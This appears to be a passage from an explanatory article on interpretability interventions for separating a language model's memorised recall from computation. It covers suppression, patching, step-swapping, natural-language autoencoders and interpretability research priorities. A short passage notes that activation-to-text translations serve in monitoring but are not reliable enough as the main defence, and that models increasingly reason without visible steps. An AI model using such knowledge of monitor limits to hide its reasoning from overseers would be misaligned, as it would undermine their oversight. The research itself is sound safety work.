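
The table covers results for one answer, assuming that the researcher has measured the effect in log-odds.

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | What a null result leaves open | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The chosen components can push the model towards the answer. | They may already have their full effect, later components may cancel the push, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong ones. | Amplify random components equally, track wrong answers too, and compare with a good ordinary prompt. |
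| Suppression | The answer depends on the components, at least under this kind of removal. | Other components may compensate (self-repair), or the model may have a second route to the answer. | Suppress an equally large random set of the same kind, and test unrelated tasks. |
| Patching | The patched activation can transfer a difference between two prompts to the output. | Other parts may carry the same information. | Patch the whole component, and repeat the patch without the part of the direction that later weights ignore. |
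| Step-swapping | The answer can follow from the proposed intermediate step. | A shortcut may outweigh the step, or the model may represent it elsewhere. | Use natural strengths, reuse the representation in new questions, and try the method on an untrained network. |
| Weight editing | The edited weights can produce or remove the behaviour. | Other weights may support it too, or the edit may have been too small. | Make equally large edits elsewhere, and test other abilities and a task the model cannot know. |

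Suppression tests whether the original answer needed a component, and step-swapping tests what the component represents, so positive results from the two complement each other. If suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" disappear, and swapping in California features at their natural strength produces "Sacramento", the two results together would be good evidence that the model answered this particular question in two steps.

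### Every method starts from sorted examples

To find out which activation patterns accompany recall, researchers first need examples that they know, or assume, to be recall, identified by a criterion from outside the model's activations. Saynova and colleagues used invented people and well-known ones, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings, and Merullo and colleagues used passages that the model could recite. The gated audit by Yan and colleagues relied on a probe trained to detect leaked questions.

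The internal method then repeats the criterion's mistakes. Suppose a researcher labels 100 answers as computed because the questions look new, but the model recalled 20 of them because their questions had leaked into the training data. A probe that learns these labels perfectly will classify the 20 recalled answers as computed and still score 100% when checked against the same labels. Changing the numbers in the questions might expose the error, but improving the probe's accuracy on these labels would not.

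Using interventions to separate memory from ability therefore extends a behavioural test but does not replace it. Once a method works on examples sorted by that test, researchers can apply it to a single answer that has no natural variants, such as a new proof. But they have to assume that the internal signs of recall are the same there as in the sorted examples, and they can't check this without sorting some of the new cases too.

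Methods that don't need labelled examples still depend on outside judgment or knowledge. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but a person or another model has to decide what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it. Step-swapping doesn't need examples of recall, but the researcher has to know that Dallas is in Texas and that Sacramento is the capital of California.

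*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe activations in words. One copy of the model writes a description, a second copy rebuilds the activation from it, and training rewards a close match to the original. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so if a description said that a model was recalling a known solution, a researcher would still need other evidence. The paper confirms its main examples with independent methods.

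### How close a full explanation is

A complete account of a network's mechanism would remove the need for sorted examples. Anyone who knows that the modular-addition network adds angles can derive its answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tested. But such accounts exist only for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

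Anthropic's interpretability team, which ran the Dallas experiment, used to focus on fully explaining neural networks in terms of interpretable parts. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now prioritises work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and there has been more progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses these translations for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

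Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models reason more internally, researchers can learn less from the written steps and have more reason to intervene on the hidden ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

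In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that networks pack unrelated concepts together less arbitrarily than many had believed. If so, researchers could study neurons directly without first training a sparse autoencoder, but they would still have to find out how the neurons combine to produce a particular answer, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic.
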